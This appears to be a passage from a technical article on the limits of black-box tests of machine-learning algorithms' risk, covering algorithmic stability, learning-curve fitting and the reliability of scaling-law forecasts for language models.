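Luo and Barber's theorem covers every black-box test. Such a test can run the algorithm any finite number of times on real, altered or simulated data, and each training set can depend on earlier results. The test has full access to the fitted models but not to the algorithm's code. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, is one example. The theorem also requires the test to be valid for every algorithm and distribution, meaning that if the algorithm risk is τ or more, the probability that the test certifies it as below τ is at most α.

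Suppose N examples are available in total and losses lie between 0 and 1. If the true algorithm risk R is below τ, the probability that a valid test certifies this is at most

α × ((R_max − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n),

apart from a small correction. R_max is the highest risk that any prediction rule could have on the distribution. With R = 0.1, τ = 0.2, R_max = 1, α = 0.05 and N = 5n, the limit is 9 per cent. A test that ignored the data and certified every algorithm at random one time in twenty would manage 5 per cent.

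The formula comes from comparing the algorithm with a second one that behaves the same way unless its training set contains an example of some rare kind, in which case it outputs the worst possible model. If 11 per cent of training sets of size 10,000 contain such an example, the second algorithm has a risk of 0.89 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.2. The probability that none of the 50,000 available examples is of the rare kind is 0.89⁵, or about 0.56, and in that case the test cannot distinguish the two algorithms. Simulated data do not help, because there are infinitely many possible examples and nothing indicates which to try. A test that wrongly certifies the second algorithm at most 5 per cent of the time can therefore certify the first at most 0.05/0.56, or about 9 per cent, of the time.

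A crude test comes close to this limit. It splits the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains on n examples from each batch, tests the model on the one left over, and compares the number of errors with a binomial distribution. With 50,000 examples and n = 10,000, there are four batches, and the test certifies the example algorithm 8 per cent of the time. Raising the limit itself to 80 per cent would take about 235,000 examples.

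Luo and Barber state the theorem for proofs that risk is low. Replacing each loss by 1 minus the loss turns it into a limit on lower bounds. The probability of certifying that the algorithm risk is above τ is at most about

α × ((R − R_min)/(τ − R_min))^(N/n),

where R_min is the lowest risk that any prediction rule could have. With R = 0.1, R_min = 0 and N = 5n, a valid test can certify a risk above 8 per cent only about 15 per cent of the time. For a risk above 5 per cent, the formula exceeds 1 and sets no limit. This agrees with the table, where four runs support a lower bound of 4.7 per cent.

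If losses have no upper limit, as with squared error, no valid test can certify low risk more often than the random test does. The lower bound from Markov's inequality still holds, because it requires only that losses be nonnegative.

These results allow for algorithms that almost nobody would write. Someone who sees four test errors close to 10 per cent will usually be right to expect a fifth like them, but this expectation assumes that training runs resemble each other, which the four runs alone cannot establish.

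### Stability and comparisons

Stability is a natural way to make that assumption precise. Luo and Barber define β as the root-mean-square change in the loss on a new example when one training example is removed. For a deterministic algorithm, they show that the root-mean-square difference between a fitted model's risk and the algorithm risk is at most √n × β. If n = 10,000 and β = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01, so testing one model is nearly as good as testing the algorithm.

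Such strong stability comes close to assuming the answer, since it makes all the fitted models about equally good. If the analyst assumes only that β is at most 2/√n, or 0.02 here, the limit on black-box tests is the same as before. This weaker assumption doesn't rule out the algorithm with the rare failure, because a given training example is almost never the one that causes the failure, so the failure adds only about 0.003 to β.

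It is also hard to confirm that an algorithm is stable by running it. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) proves limits on such tests and shows that full access to the fitted models relaxes these limits only slightly, because the fitting process is still a black box. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) adds further limits that depend on how much computation is available for training and evaluating models.

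Comparing two algorithms is just as hard. If one's algorithm risk is lower than the other's by Δ, a valid test can detect this with probability at most about α(1 + Δ/Δ_max)^(N/n), where Δ_max is the largest possible difference between two prediction rules. With α = 0.05, Δ = 0.05, Δ_max = 1 and N = 5n, that is 6.4 per cent. As before, assuming stability makes no difference unless the stability is very strong. A shared test set is enough to compare two fitted models, so a benchmark that tests one trained model per algorithm ranks the models. It ranks the algorithms only if we assume that other training runs would give similar results.

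### Fitting a learning curve

People who measure learning curves accept that assumption and usually add another, that the curve follows a simple formula. The most common one is

error(n) = a × n^(−b) + c.

Here a sets the scale, b sets how fast the error falls, and c is the level the curve approaches as n grows. A computer finds the three values that minimize the squared differences between the formula and the measured errors. Theorists have proved formulas of this kind for some linear models, but for most algorithms the formula is only a description that has often fitted well.

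*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) tested it on 18 datasets with 303 to 53,940 rows. Each of 127 graduate students trained standard algorithms on three of the datasets, at seven sizes from 1 to 100 per cent of the training data. Of the 1,648 fitted curves, 78 per cent explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in error. The share was 92 per cent for boosted trees but 48 per cent for ridge regression, whose error on one housing dataset briefly rose as n grew. The students all had the same instructions and random seed, but their values of b for the same algorithm and dataset typically varied by about 14 per cent because they prepared the data differently.

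Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, looked for curves that the formula cannot describe. They trained 24 algorithms with default settings on 72 curated classification datasets, starting from 16 examples and increasing n by about 9 per cent at a time. They averaged each point over 25 repeats. They counted a curve as well behaved if the error never rises with n and each additional example helps less than the one before. About 14 per cent of the curves significantly violated at least one of these conditions, although the method could produce up to 5 per cent false alarms.

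| Algorithm | Share of badly behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Some of these curves rise to a peak and then fall again. For linear discriminant analysis, the peak comes where n roughly equals the number of input features. On about 7 per cent of all curves, the error rose and had not recovered by the largest n. Rescaling the features rarely solved the problem. When Yan and colleagues fitted a power law with one extra parameter, its typical squared error was more than ten times larger on curves that rose somewhere than on curves that never rose.

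Assuming that the learning curve is well behaved would give bounds in both directions. Suppose the algorithm risk is 0.12 at n = 8,000 and 0.10 at n = 10,000. If the curve never rises, the risk at n = 12,000 is at most 0.10. If each example helps less than the one before, the next 2,000 examples cannot lower the risk by more than the last 2,000 did, so the risk is at least 0.08. However, this lower bound reaches zero at n = 20,000 and becomes vacuous, and Yan and colleagues found in their measurements that the assumption is often false for some algorithms.

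### What the constant term estimates

The constant c estimates the limit of one algorithm's risk with one group of settings. The fitted curve never goes below c, but c is not a lower bound on the risk of other algorithms, because it combines errors that no model could avoid with errors that a better algorithm would not make.

Even as an estimate, c can be badly wrong. Suppose the true error is 1/log₁₀(n), which goes to zero very slowly. At n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 the errors are 0.333, 0.25 and 0.2. The formula fits all three exactly with b = 0.22 and c = 0.125, although the true limit is zero. Its forecast for a million examples is close, 0.170 against a true value of 0.167, but for ten billion examples it is 0.131 against a true value of 0.1. A good fit and a good short-range forecast therefore do not show that c is right.

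*A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) found the same problem in simulated curves of error against resources such as computation or model size. The true constant was zero in every case, but the fitted one accounted for between 1 and 98 per cent of the error, depending on the shape of the curve.

Errors in c matter most when someone uses the curve to plan data collection. One of Ding's datasets covers 7,043 telephone company customers, and the task is to predict which of them will leave. The error is 1 minus the AUC. For boosted trees, the fit gives a = 0.737, b = 0.417 and c = 0.137, and Ding calculates that an error of 0.15 would take about 16,500 examples. With the same a and b, it would take about 5,700 examples if c were 0.130 and about 30,000 if c were 0.140. If c were 0.150, no number of examples would be enough. On a credit dataset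 with 1,000 rows, the forecasts for the same target are 556,000 examples for a random forest and 2.8 billion for logistic regression, both of which Ding marks as unreliable.

A constant estimated for one method does not limit the error of other methods either. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of language models of four sizes, all trained with one recipe on the same 200 million tokens. The curve levelled off at 3.43 as the number of parameters grew, and this value varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds. Yet averaging the outputs of three 300-million-parameter models trained on the same data gave a loss below 3.43.

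Without assumptions, no test can establish a positive lower bound on the error of a flexible class of models. *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) studies lower bounds on the lowest population risk of any allowed model. If no allowed model fits the training data perfectly, α times the lowest training risk is a valid bound, where α is the allowed probability that the bound is wrong. But if the class can fit far more than n² examples perfectly, any valid bound is nearly always zero. For n = 10,000 and a class that can fit a billion examples, a bound with 95 per cent confidence can be positive at most 10 per cent of the time. Held-out data therefore cannot show that a very flexible model has a small excess risk. They can show that its excess risk is large if another allowed model has a clearly lower test error.

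### Forecasts beyond the data

An extrapolated curve can be too high or too low, and the fit puts no limit on the error. Such forecasts matter most for large language models, because developers cannot afford many full-size training runs. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens and used the formula to extrapolate their losses to 500 billion. They used these forecasts to choose a learning rate (the step size) for a model with 12 billion parameters. That model did better on two sets of multiple-choice questions than one whose settings came from μTransfer, a method that carries over settings tuned on a smaller model. This supports the forecasts only indirectly, because forecasts that rank the losses correctly can identify a good learning rate even if the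 predicted values are wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) reports forecasts that were too low and too high for models that match images with text. For one model, the forecast accuracy was 0.777 (95 per cent interval 0.771 to 0.783) and the measured accuracy was 0.784. For a larger model, the forecast was 0.801 and the measured accuracy was 0.795. Both errors are small, but the first result lies outside its interval. Such intervals usually account for measurement noise but assume the formula is correct. Another model fell short of its forecast because its training repeated the same data many times.

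The choice of formula can greatly affect prediction error. In *Skaling* (2026), a new formula predicted the loss of 112 high-compute training runs from runs that used less compute, with an average error of 0.6 per cent. The usual formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and tokens, had an error 3.9 times as large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a fitted law by its predictions for larger runs left out of the fit, at the scale where people will use it to make decisions.

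The effect of uncertainty about b also grows the further one extrapolates, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If b is off by 0.02, the part of the error above c is off by about 5 per cent after a tenfold extrapolation and 15 per cent after a thousandfold one. Any error in c is additional.

Forecasts of performance on specific tasks are less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found that task performance followed a close linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) had more success by fitting accuracy directly to computation. Its forecasts for runs with up to 6.7 times as much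 computation had an average error below 3 percentage points. The paper left out runs with accuracy close to random guessing, so it does not show that one can predict when a model will begin to do a task.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace many failures to poor tuning. They fitted curves to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for each model size, no regular curve appeared. With 256 combinations, the forecasts were accurate. When extrapolated farther, curves fitted to separate samples of 128 runs diverged, mainly because their estimates of the constant term differed.

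They then compared two versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, that rescale the signals between layers at different points. Rescaling before each block of the network worked better at every size they tested. The fitted curves keep this order at all larger sizes if both versions share one constant term, but eventually reverse it if each version has its own. Both fits predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the measurements do not show which version would be better at very large sizes.
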